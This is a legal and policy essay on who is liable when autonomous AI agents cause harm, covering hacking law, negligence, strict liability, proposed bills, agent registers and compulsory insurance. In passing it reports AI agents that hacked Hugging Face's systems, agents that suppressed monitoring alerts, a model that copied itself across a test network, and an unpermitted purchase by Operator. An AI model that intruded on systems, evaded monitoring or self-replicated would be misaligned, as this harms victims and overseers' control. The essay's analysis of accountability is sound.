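The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that the agents were entering Hugging Face's systems, let alone wanted them to. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the law as it now stands for a charge.

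Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment that included a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But the agents are software, so they cannot commit a crime for which OpenAI would be liable.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks this defence gets weaker with each incident. The first company whose agents hacked someone could say it did not know they would. After several incidents, Kajunju argues, a company that runs such agents does so knowingly. But knowing that something will probably happen eventually is different from knowing that it is happening. A carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people, and this does not make it a murderer. Kajunju's argument would be more likely to succeed in the Netherlands, where the court convicted Pertsev of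 money laundering because he had accepted a significant chance that deposits came from crime.

The act also lets victims sue for damages, but they must show a violation, which usually requires proving intent. They cannot sue under the act for negligent software design, which is close to what Hugging Face would want to allege.

The 400 users in the running example would also have difficulty bringing a hacking claim, because they gave the household agent access to their accounts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, since he was entitled to use the database. Misusing access that someone has given you may be fraud or theft, but it generally doesn't violate the act.

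### Negligence and the unlocked tiger

A negligence claim does not require intent. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. Nelson calls this "probably a decent framework", although he hesitates to call the models tigers.

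Hugging Face could make a fairly good case on these lines. OpenAI chose to test agents with hacking skills and has said that they carried out the attack, so causation would be easy to prove. The dispute would be over whether its precautions were reasonable. If OpenAI knew by July what its agents had done in May, it would be hard to argue that another escape was unforeseeable. California's attorney general already calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Hugging Face would also have to show a kind of loss that negligence law covers. The cost of investigating an intrusion is a financial loss, for which California requires a "special relationship", and the two companies had no transaction that could easily create one.

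A bigger problem arises if a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its agents still do harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework in that case. An incident in February 2025 shows how this could happen. OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Haykel (2025) points out in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that OpenAI had built in safeguards against exactly this kind of purchase. If a court found those safeguards reasonable, the reporter would lose a negligence claim and have to pay for the eggs, unless a contract or a payment law helped.

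The users in the running example would have a much weaker negligence claim against the developer of the open-weight model than Hugging Face would have against OpenAI. The developer did not run the agent, did not know it existed and never invited the users to trust it with money, whereas the people behind bZx had invited deposits. The users would have the best chance if they could show that the developer knew its model was prone to payment errors and recommended it for handling payments anyway.

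### Abnormally dangerous activities

Nelson's comparison understates the liability of tiger owners. In most US states, someone who keeps a wild animal is liable for the harm it does even if the cage was locked. Courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists factors for courts to consider, including how likely and how serious the harm is, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, whether the activity is common, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers.

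Training and testing the most capable models is uncommon, since few companies can afford it. It is less clear whether care could eliminate the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability because carelessness had probably caused the leak, and negligence law can deal with carelessness. A claimant against OpenAI therefore has to choose what to emphasise, because evidence that better security would have contained the agents helps a negligence claim but suggests that the activity is not abnormally dangerous if done properly.

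The rule also covers mainly physical harm to people, land or goods. An intrusion into a company's servers probably would not qualify, and $2 million paid to the wrong people almost certainly would not. To help the household users, a court would have to extend the rule to non-physical harm and also treat publishing a general-purpose model as the dangerous activity.

### California's lawsuit and the private claims

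California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main allegations: that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance (roughly, an unreasonable interference with the safety or comfort of a whole community), and that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety and security. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (quoted in AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

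Both claims avoid the problem of intent to hack, because they concern what people at OpenAI knew, did and said. The word "knowingly" probably matters to the nuisance claim. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies over lead paint, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing the danger. But lead paint was already on the walls of many houses, whereas Bonta has to persuade a judge that the possibility of further attacks is enough of a threat to the public.

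OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. Publishing such reports may hurt OpenAI's case, since the complaint cites its disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. Other developers could conclude from this that they should publish less.

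Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he calls risky. That would not necessarily compensate anyone whose systems the agents entered. Hugging Face has decided not to sue, according to *Media Monitor*. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI was facing another lawsuit over its agents' attacks by the end of September, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

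### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration has argued that existing liability law would do more for AI safety than new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 9 October the president's AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

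Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, answers that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is true of the hacking law if no human intended the intrusion. It is less clearly true of civil claims, because a careless developer might still have to pay for negligence. But the gap Weil describes remains when the developer was careful or when negligence law does not cover the kind of loss involved. Bessent's principle would make creators liable in those cases, but existing law often does not, so Bessent's position is in a way an argument for changing the law.

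Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, says in Eastland's article that it is unclear whether AI companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Courts could resolve this one case at a time, but companies often settle before a court decides, as Character.AI and Google did.

### Three proposals

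Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley supports new rules, and the White House and much of his party disagree with him (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

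Under the bill described in 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, operators would be liable for hacking damage that they knowingly and recklessly let their agents cause. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

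The developer's standard is close to negligence, so the bill would not make careful developers liable. It would mainly let prosecutors and victims use the hacking law without proving that a human wanted the intrusion. But "should have known" is a low standard for a crime that carries a prison sentence. Anyone who trains a capable model in 2026 should know that it may be able to hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

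Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc says that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would not need to know anything about OpenAI's security to bring a claim. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the draft as a way for people harmed by AI to recover damages, whereas the Hawley and Murphy bill also provides for punishment.

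The third proposal, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. It would classify developing and releasing the most capable models as an abnormally dangerous activity, which courts might not do without a statute. It would apply only to catastrophic harm and only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run, a threshold that each legislature could change. Developers whose work contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable.

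| | Hawley and Murphy bill | Trahan draft | Future of Life Institute model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent hacks a computer | An AI developer's agent harms a third party | A frontier model causes a catastrophe |
| Fault | Developer: no reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known the agent could hack. Operator: knowing and reckless | None | None |
| Harm covered | Damage or loss from hacking | Harm to third parties | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion in property damage |
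| Defences | Reasonable safeguards; no reason to know of the ability to hack | Reasonable care is not a defence | Autonomous or unexpected behaviour is not a defence; for published weights, only foreseeable harm within five years counts |

The model bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. The Hawley and Murphy bill fits that incident well but would not cover an agent that gave someone instructions for making a weapon. Liability under either bill does not depend on a defect in the product, whereas under the AI LEAD Act it largely does.

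### The case for strict developer liability

The argument for making developers pay regardless of fault has three premises. The first is that developers control the risk. They decide how to train a model, how thoroughly to test it and whether to release it. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed why this control can favour strict liability even if courts judge carelessness perfectly. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may release a model that does more harm than good.

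Suppose a release would earn a developer *B*, reasonable precautions cost *x*, and a probability *p* remains of an accident that costs other people *L*. The developer will release the model under each rule if

$$\text{negligence: } B > x \qquad\qquad \text{strict liability: } B > x + pL$$

If the release earns $3 million and precautions cost $1 million, a developer that only has to be careful would gain $2 million by releasing the model. If the precautions still leave a 1% chance of a $500 million accident, the expected harm is $5 million. A developer that must pay for any accident would then expect to lose $3 million, so it would either find a safer design or not release the model.

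Open-weight models fit this premise badly. A developer cannot monitor or correct copies of a model it has published, and strangers can remove the safety restrictions. The developer also earns little or nothing from most uses. If the release in the example were worth another $10 million to the public, it would be worth making despite the risk, but strict liability would still prevent it. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say improve transparency and help defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the opposite effect is more likely.

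A supporter can reply that the developer chose to publish the weights, and that everyone knows strangers will alter them. The model bill reflects this argument in part, but limits liability for published weights to five years and to foreseeable harm. Oddly, though, it exempts someone who strips the safeguards from a published model on a modest computer, because that person is not a frontier developer, and leaves the original developer liable. The claimant could still sue the person who altered the model under other laws, but would have to find them first.

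Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard propose a gentler approach to open models, based on medieval English animal law. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) explains that they compare AI systems with accountable owners to dogs. Low-risk systems without owners, such as an open model that thousands of people have modified, are foxes, which the law largely tolerated. The creator of such a system would be liable for sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are wolves, which medieval communities killed. The approach depends on someone recognising the danger in advance, and the household agent appeared low-risk until it lost $2 million.

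The second premise is that developers can pay. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that no victim, operator or insurer could absorb the largest losses, and that AI companies use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses. This is persuasive for the richest companies, but Character Technologies, a well-known developer, went bankrupt. Strict liability also gives a developer little reason for caution if it has few assets. In the numerical example, a startup with $2 million in assets and a 1% chance of losing them has an expected loss of only $20,000, so it would release the model that a rich company would hold back.

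The model bill exempts small developers so that liability does not ruin them, but this leaves their victims to rely on other laws. It also assumes that the amount of computing power used to train a model is a good guide to how dangerous the model is. That assumption may become less accurate as developers find ways to train capable models with less computing power. Lowering the threshold would cover a larger number of dangerous models, but also more companies that could not pay damages.

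The third premise is that injured people cannot prove fault, because the developer holds the evidence about training and safety decisions. Strict liability removes much of that burden, though a claimant must still prove that the model caused the harm. It might also make developers slightly more candid. Admitting poor security in a report is damaging in a negligence case, but matters less if the developer has to pay anyway. Haykel discusses encouraging openness in a very different way, by giving developers immunity in exchange for outside audits and public disclosures. That might prevent more accidents, but the victims of the remaining ones would have nobody to sue and would need a fund to compensate them.

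If claimants can recover from a rich developer without proving anything about its conduct, they have little reason to pursue the operator. Operators might then take less care, even though they decide which accounts an agent can use and how much it can spend. The model bill makes this worse by voiding any contract that requires an operator to reimburse a developer for liability under the bill. A developer could still cut off careless customers if it sells access to its model, but not if it has published the weights.

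Courts can partly address this problem by dividing responsibility. In a case against Tesla that Haykel cites, a US jury in August 2025 for the first time held a carmaker liable for a crash involving its automated driving system. The jury found Tesla only partly responsible because the driver was also at fault. A similar division would give careless operators a reason to improve. It would affect hidden operators less, because they already expect to pay nothing. The worry about weakening operators' incentives is therefore least convincing when claimants most need to sue someone else.

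### What the developer of the household agent's model would owe

The Hawley and Murphy bill would not help the 400 users, because the agent did not hack anything. If the agent had broken into a bank's systems to move the $2 million, the model's developer would need to show that it had put reasonable safeguards in place. A court would have to decide whether a safeguard is reasonable if anyone who downloads the model can remove it. If no safeguard on published weights could meet that standard, the bill would impose something close to strict liability on open-weight developers, although only for hacking.

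The users would do better under a rule like the one in Trahan's draft. They had no contract with the developer, so they can argue strongly that they are third parties, and the developer could not avoid liability by showing that it was careful. If lost money counts as harm, they could collect $1.7 million from the developer after taking the $300,000 in the wallet. The developer's best defense would be that it made a model and the operator made the agent. If a court accepted that, the agent's developer under the rule would be the operator, whom nobody can find.

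The model bill would give the users nothing. Their $2 million loss is far below its $1 billion threshold for property damage. The bill adds up damage over twelve months, so the total could pass the threshold if a fault in the model caused more than 500 similar failures in a year. Even then, the developers would argue that money sent to the wrong account is not damaged property. The users also could not use the bill against the host or the token holders, because it exempts hosts and does not count passive investors as developers. It would leave the users' other claims intact.

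This developer's control over the risk is a weak reason to make it pay the full $1.7 million. It could have tested how the model handles payments and warned against using it unsupervised, but only the operator could have limited what the household agent was allowed to spend. A better reason is that the developer may be able to absorb a loss that would badly hurt 400 households. But that argument is about spreading the cost, and it applies equally to anyone else with enough money.

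## Proposals to register AI agents and their operators

Developers and funders matter so much to the 400 users because nobody can find the operator. Several proposals would address this before any harm occurs by registering agents and the people behind them. Most countries already register companies, ships and cars. A number plate usually lets the victim of a collision find out who owns the car, although it doesn't prevent collisions.

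### What an entry must contain

A register entry helps an injured user if it contains an identifier for the agent, the name of the human or company responsible for it, an address where they accept court papers, and some proof that the entry matches the agent that acted. The register also has to keep old entries, because whoever was responsible on the day of the loss may since have transferred the agent.

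Proof of the match is the hardest of these to supply. The usual method is a digital signature. The agent signs its messages with a secret key, and the register publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. If the household agent had signed every payment instruction, the users' banks would have evidence tying the $2 million to one entry in the register.

A signature shows only that the sender had the key, and a thief who copied the key could also sign messages. To show which software acted, the register can also hold a fingerprint of the program, a short code computed from its files that changes whenever the files change. But an agent that edits its own instructions changes its fingerprint, so somebody must keep updating the entry.

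Even a complete and accurate register entry doesn't make the named person liable. Legislators would have to decide whether that person is liable for everything the agent does or only for their own negligence. Under the second rule, users would know whom to sue but would still have to prove negligence.

### Identifiers for AI systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, also starts from the problem that after an incident, an investigator may not know whom to investigate or whom to contact to shut a system down. The paper proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID linked to information that others can look up. This would help if a service ran hundreds of copies of a model and one of them went wrong. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where AI systems could have a large impact, for example by moving money or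 contacting people.

*Law at the Speed of AI*, by the lawyer Natasha Blycha and colleagues, objects that an identifier can show that an agent took part in something without showing which legal person is responsible for it. Whether an identifier shows who is responsible depends on what information the issuer attaches to it. An ID could link to a name and address, and later work by Chan and colleagues includes ways of binding an agent's identity to a person.

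It is less clear who would issue the IDs. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), written by the research organisation Gradient Institute, finds that the technical standards for such credentials are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists. A commercial platform can issue IDs to its own agents, but it has no incentive to vouch for an agent that someone runs on their own machine. MJ Rathbun's operator, who used free software on a rented server, would have had no one to issue the agent an ID.

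Identifiers are also easy to create in bulk. The Australian AI Safety Institute reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. Unless the issuer ties every ID to a verified person, an agent with a bad record can return under a new ID.

Blockchain identities can also leave an agent's operator unidentified. Under ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on Ethereum, each agent's entry is a token held in a wallet. The token points to a file that describes the agent and gives the internet addresses where other software can reach it. Whoever controls the wallet controls the entry and can transfer it to another wallet. The file need not name a person or give an address for serving legal papers.

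An ERC-8004 entry could help users prove which agent misdirected their money, but it might lead them only to a wallet rather than to its operator. The operator could add a credential from a bank or government that had checked their passport, but this would be voluntary and would rely on a check made outside the blockchain.

### A register that refuses ownerless agents

Blycha and colleagues propose a much stricter system. Every agent that does consequential work would have a register entry linked to an identified human or company. Before the agent acted, separate software would check that the agent still matched its entry and that the act fell within terms the responsible person had approved. The software could then allow the act, block it or refer it to a human. If the agent created a sub-agent, the sub-agent would get its own entry, with no wider authority than the agent that created it,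 and the same person would remain responsible even after the sub-agent no longer existed.

The paper tests this design against the failures that the Gradient Institute catalogued, including agents with no principal, or person on whose behalf they act. The Australian AI Safety Institute observes that current law resolves harm by finding a principal against whom the victim has recourse. An agent may lack one because somebody designed it to act for itself, or because it has outlived or become detached from its principal. The report says such agents raise the question of whether agents should have legal personhood, which it leaves to lawmakers and legal scholars.

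*Law at the Speed of AI* also leaves the question of personhood open, but offers a practical answer. An agent set up to act for itself could not register, because the register would not accept agents whose ownership is unclear. An agent that loses its principal would lose its authority when its credential expires or it misses a scheduled check-in, and other participants in the system would then refuse to deal with it.

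This would work fairly well for an operator who had died or lost interest. The agent could do only limited further damage within the system, and the users could look for the last registered person or that person's estate. The fifty token holders would have to decide who was responsible before registering anything, most likely by forming a company.

But an agent that has lost its authority may keep operating. The household agent could go on spending its $300,000 with any host that didn't check the register. A business that hasn't heard that a credential was cancelled can also keep relying on it until it expires. Short-lived credentials reduce this delay, but the Australian AI Safety Institute points out that frequent reissue works poorly for long-running agents.

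The public part of this register would not show names. The registrar would know who was responsible, and a business dealing with the agent would learn it from the agent's credential. A household that had kept no copy of the credential would have to ask the registrar, presumably with a court order. Publishing an address for service for every agent would be a simple improvement. The address could be a law firm's, which would keep the operator's name private until somebody had a claim.

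Nobody has yet shown that the system works. Blycha and colleagues say their statements about preventing failures are design claims that need a formal specification, and they plan simulations. They also invite governments and companies to approach them for confidential commercial discussions, so they have a financial interest in the system.

Governments have done less so far. The EU's AI Act requires providers to register certain high-risk systems in a public database. The database lists each system and its provider rather than each agent someone runs, and most agents probably fall outside the requirement. A November 2026 report in *The Straits Times*, which the paper cites, says Singapore is exploring whether to adapt the internet's domain name system to track AI agents, and whether it needs a national register.

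### A US address for foreign developers

Title IV of the AI LEAD Act, the Senate bill that would class AI systems as products, is much narrower. According to Durbin and Hawley, a foreign developer would have to designate an agent to accept court papers before making an AI system available in the United States. The Attorney General would keep a public register of these agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that had not named one.

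If the model in the running example came from abroad, Title IV would let the users look up an American address and deliver their lawsuit there. Delivering it in another country often means going through that country's authorities under the Hague Service Convention, which can take months.

The bill would probably not lead to the household agent's operator. It requires foreign developers to name an agent for service of process, and it defines developers broadly enough to include anyone who codes or substantially modifies a system. A foreign operator who had built the household agent would therefore be covered, but one who was hiding would ignore the requirement. An American operator would not be subject to it.

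An address for service also doesn't guarantee jurisdiction or payment. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the US Supreme Court let Pennsylvania treat a company's registration there as consent to lawsuits on any subject, but Pennsylvania had a statute that expressly provided for this. Durbin and Hawley's summary includes no such provision. If the developer has no property in the United States, the users would need a foreign court to enforce their judgment.

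The ban on unregistered developers would be hard to enforce against open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw copies that are already published. The bill's rule making deployers liable in place of developers who can't be reached might be more effective, because it gives American businesses a reason to avoid foreign developers that nobody could sue.

### Drones and company owners

Drone registration is a useful comparison because a drone, like an agent, can do harm while its operator is out of sight. In the United States, owners must register most drones that weigh over 250 grams. Since March 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has enforced a rule that these drones broadcast an ID number, their position and that of the controls or take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive the number, but only the FAA can match it to an owner. The FAA can then give the owner's details to the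 police.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that local police often knew little about this system, and that the FAA had no clear timetable for giving them easy access to owners' details. Good figures on how many owners comply are hard to find. People who buy new drones can comply easily because manufacturers build in the broadcast, but an agent that someone assembles at home from an open-weight model has no manufacturer to build in an equivalent.

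Figures from company ownership registers are not encouraging. Since 2016, most British companies have had to name anyone with significant control over them, which usually means more than 25% of the shares or votes. Global Witness, a campaign group, found in 2018 that about 335,000 companies said they had no such person, which can be true. If the token holders in the running example registered under the same threshold, they could honestly report that nobody controlled the agent, because the largest holder has only 20%.

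For years the British company register also accepted information without verifying it. The first person convicted of filing false information, in 2018, had named a government minister as a company director to show how easy it was to do so. Compulsory identity checks began in November 2025. A separate British register covers foreign companies that own land. Researchers at the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick found in 2023 that the owners' details were missing or not public for about 70% of the properties it covered, often because the properties were held through trusts.

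The United States had trouble collecting the information. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report their owners by January 2025, but it had received around 10 million reports by early December 2024. Court challenges then interrupted the scheme, and the Treasury later exempted American companies.

These registers still help investigators and claimants who would otherwise have no information to start from. But experience with them suggests that a register of AI agents would need identity checks, a rule for services with no dominant owner, and penalties that authorities actually impose. It would also attract people willing to lend their names for a fee, or companies with no assets. Users could then sue the registered operator but would recover no money unless registration required proof of insurance.

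### Operators who will not register

The main objection to all these proposals is that the operators claimants most need to identify will not register. Someone who plans to steal from users has no reason to give a name and address. The register might then consist mostly of responsible businesses that claimants could have found anyway.

The usual reply is that other businesses can refuse to deal with unregistered agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls this an admission rule and notes that any organisation can adopt it without waiting for others. To earn or spend money, an agent needs a host, a payment service and somebody to trade with. If the banks of the 400 households had rejected instructions from unregistered agents, the operator would have had to register or give up the business.

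Banks would first have to recognize that they were dealing with an agent. The household agent might log in with a user's password. The Australian AI Safety Institute warns that an undeclared agent can use the interface meant for humans, since capable agents increasingly solve the puzzles websites use to block software. A bank could require agents to use a separate interface, but agents that conceal what they are would keep using the one meant for humans.

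A single supplier willing to serve unregistered agents can also undermine other suppliers' refusals. Conway already offers servers without an identity check, and a host in one country need not follow another country's rules. An agent might not need a willing host at all. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an experiment by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model copied itself to every machine on an eight-machine network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. Payment services and customers that refused to deal with such a copy would still limit what it could buy or sell.

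Businesses have little reason to refuse unregistered agents voluntarily, because they would lose paying customers and most of the benefit would go to strangers. A legislature could change that by making a business pay for any harm it helps an unregistered agent cause. The EU's product liability directive already does something similar by holding distributors liable when they can't name their supplier. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a milder rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

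The objection that determined criminals would avoid a register is strongest for fraud, but many missing operators are not fraudsters. Some have died, lost interest or never thought about liability. Someone like Rathbun's operator, who eventually came forward, might well have registered if GitHub had required it. A register with regular renewals seems worth having for these cases.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

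A register collects the names of thousands of operators who will never harm anyone. Some of them have good reasons to stay anonymous. For example, one may be a dissident whose agent collects news from a censored country, and another may be hiding from a violent former partner. A leak could expose all of them at once. Court orders to identify a particular operator affect far fewer people, because a judge first looks at the claim.

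Courts have been more willing to accept registers that keep names from the general public. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of company owners to everyone, because it interfered too seriously with the owners' privacy. People with a legitimate interest can still get access, and they should include anyone a company has harmed. The same year, in *Brennan v. Dickson*, a US appeals court rejected a drone user's privacy challenge to the rule that drones must broadcast identification, which shows the public a number rather than a name.

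Free speech protection is a bigger obstacle in the United States. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people behind it. The city argued that the ordinance helped identify those responsible for fraud, false advertising and libel, but the court replied that it was not limited to such handbills. A law that required every agent that publishes text to be registered could fail for the same reason.

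A narrower law covering only agents that handle other people's money or records would have a much better chance in court. It would include the household agent but not agents like Rathbun's, so a victim in Shambaugh's position would still depend on subpoenas. That seems a reasonable place to draw the line, because anonymity has some claim to protection for a blog but very little for a bill-payment service.

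### Finding an owner for an ownerless agent

Registration comes too late for agents that are already running without an owner. Fagan, a law professor, proposes assigning them new owners under two old rules of property law. Under accession, the owner of a thing also owns something else closely connected to it, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Under first possession, an unowned thing, such as a wild animal, belongs to whoever first takes control of it.

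If an untraceable agent sits on a server that only one firm uses, Fagan would apply accession and give the firm ownership. For example, an employee might write an agent and leave the firm, and that agent might later create another that nobody recognises. The new agent probably came from inside the firm, so the firm should own it. If the agent has moved to a commercial cloud, its connection to the server's owner is much weaker. The cloud company only rents out space and has no more reason than anyone else to improve the agent, so Fagan would let people compete to capture it.

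Fagan would award the race to the first person to gain decrypted access to the agent's code, which is easy to verify because a person either controls the code or does not. The losers' effort is wasted, but Fagan thinks the rule is still efficient if the benefit of capture exceeds that waste. Legislators would have to change the computer crime laws that forbid many attempts at capture.

Some agents would cost more to capture than they are worth, and others, such as one that sends fraudulent emails, would be a burden to own. Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty for capturing these agents. Fagan thinks making the government the automatic owner would achieve little, because it could not control an agent until somebody captured it, and its claim would discourage others from trying. However, people could release harmful agents to collect the bounty, and the payer could not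 check where an untraceable agent came from.

When somebody has deliberately made an agent untraceable, Fagan wants it to go to a party able to bear the "associated liabilities". That plainly covers harm the agent does under its new owner, but it is less clear who would pay for earlier harm, such as the $2 million that the household agent has already misdirected.

If a new owner inherited every debt, nobody would want the agent, since capturing it would bring in $300,000 and cost $2 million. The Superfund law similarly discouraged people from buying old industrial sites, because a buyer could have to pay for contamination that predated the purchase. In 2002, Congress protected buyers who investigate a site first and meet certain other conditions.

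If the new owner did not inherit the users' claims, the finder would take the wallet ahead of the users. The finder could even be the hidden operator, who already has the key and so would easily claim the wallet first and could keep the money.

A better rule would let the users claim against the agent's new owner, but only up to the value of what the new owner took. Under a similar rule in Roman law, if an ox injured someone and was then sold, the victim could claim against the buyer, who could either pay for the damage or hand over the ox. The finder would also need a reward for the work, as people who rescue ships receive under salvage law. With a reward of 10%, the finder of the household agent would keep $30,000 and the users would share $270,000, or $675 each. The original operator would still owe the remaining $1.73 million if anyone ever found them.

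## Compulsory insurance, bonds and funds for untraced wrongdoers

A good register would let users find out whom to sue, but that person might be unable to pay. If the operator of the household agent owns nothing beyond the $300,000 in the wallet, the users lose $1.7 million whatever a court decides. An operator in that position also has less reason to prevent the loss.

### Why an operator with little to lose takes too little care

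Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the standard model. An operator spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would cost other people *L*. An operator with assets *A* can lose no more than the smaller of *A* and *L*. The two sides of the comparison below are therefore the costs that matter to everyone together and the costs that matter to the operator:

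$$\text{everyone: } x + p(x)\,L \qquad\qquad \text{operator: } x + p(x)\min(A, L)$$

Suppose the household agent has a 10% chance each year of losing $2 million, and a second check on unusual payments would cut that chance to 4% at a cost of $50,000 a year. The check is worth buying because it prevents $120,000 of expected harm a year. But an operator who can lose no more than $300,000 saves only $18,000 by buying it, and would need about $833,000 at stake to break even. If that operator is also hidden, with only a one in five chance of being traced and made to pay, the saving falls to $3,600.

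Some safeguards reduce the size of a loss instead of its probability, and these can be worth nothing to the operator. A daily payment limit that cut the loss from $2 million to $500,000 would save users $1.5 million, but the operator would lose everything it has in either case. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, find that in such cases it can be best to ban people with too few assets from the activity.

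The operator may also run a service that isn't worth its risks. Without the second check, they expect accidents to cost them $30,000 a year, so they will launch the agent if it earns more than that. Even with the check, the agent's total cost to everyone is $130,000 a year: $50,000 for the check and $80,000 in expected harm.

Shavell shows that a negligence rule works somewhat better than strict liability here, because an operator who takes proper care escapes liability altogether. In the example, an operator with $500,000 at stake would buy the check under a negligence rule, but the household operator has less than that.

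### What compulsory insurance changes

Few operators in this position would insure voluntarily. Full cover for the agent without the check would cost $200,000 a year, ignoring the insurer's own costs, and 85% of that would pay for losses that the users would otherwise bear.

If the law requires $2 million of cover and the premium depends on whether the operator buys the check, spending $50,000 on the check saves the operator $120,000 by cutting the premium from $200,000 to $80,000. The operator also bears the full annual cost of the service, which is $130,000 for the premium and the check together, and will close the service if it earns less than that.

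This depends on the insurer knowing whether the operator has bought the check. If it can't tell, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured operator gains nothing from taking care. An uninsured operator with $1 million at stake would buy the check, since it would save them $60,000, but would drop it once they had full cover. Compulsory insurance can therefore make agents more dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that the premium leaves the operator with less to lose. If the household operator pays $100,000 for $1 million of cover, only $200,000 remains at stake, and the check is worth $12,000 to them instead of $18,000.

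Insurers can generally inspect equipment more easily than behaviour, and an AI agent involves both. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes blockchain wallets with built-in daily limits and lists of permitted transactions, which an insurer could verify by reading the code. The insurer would find it much harder to check whether anyone reads the complaints, or whether the agent has rewritten its instructions since the last inspection.

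An insurer could refuse to cover an agent that had changed, but users would then lose out because of a change they couldn't have known about. British motor law largely avoids this problem by making insurers pay victims despite many kinds of policy breach, though the insurer can then try to recover the money from the policyholder. Victims can also claim directly from the insurer. Under a similar rule for agents, users could claim without knowing who the operator was, though the insurer would need to know.

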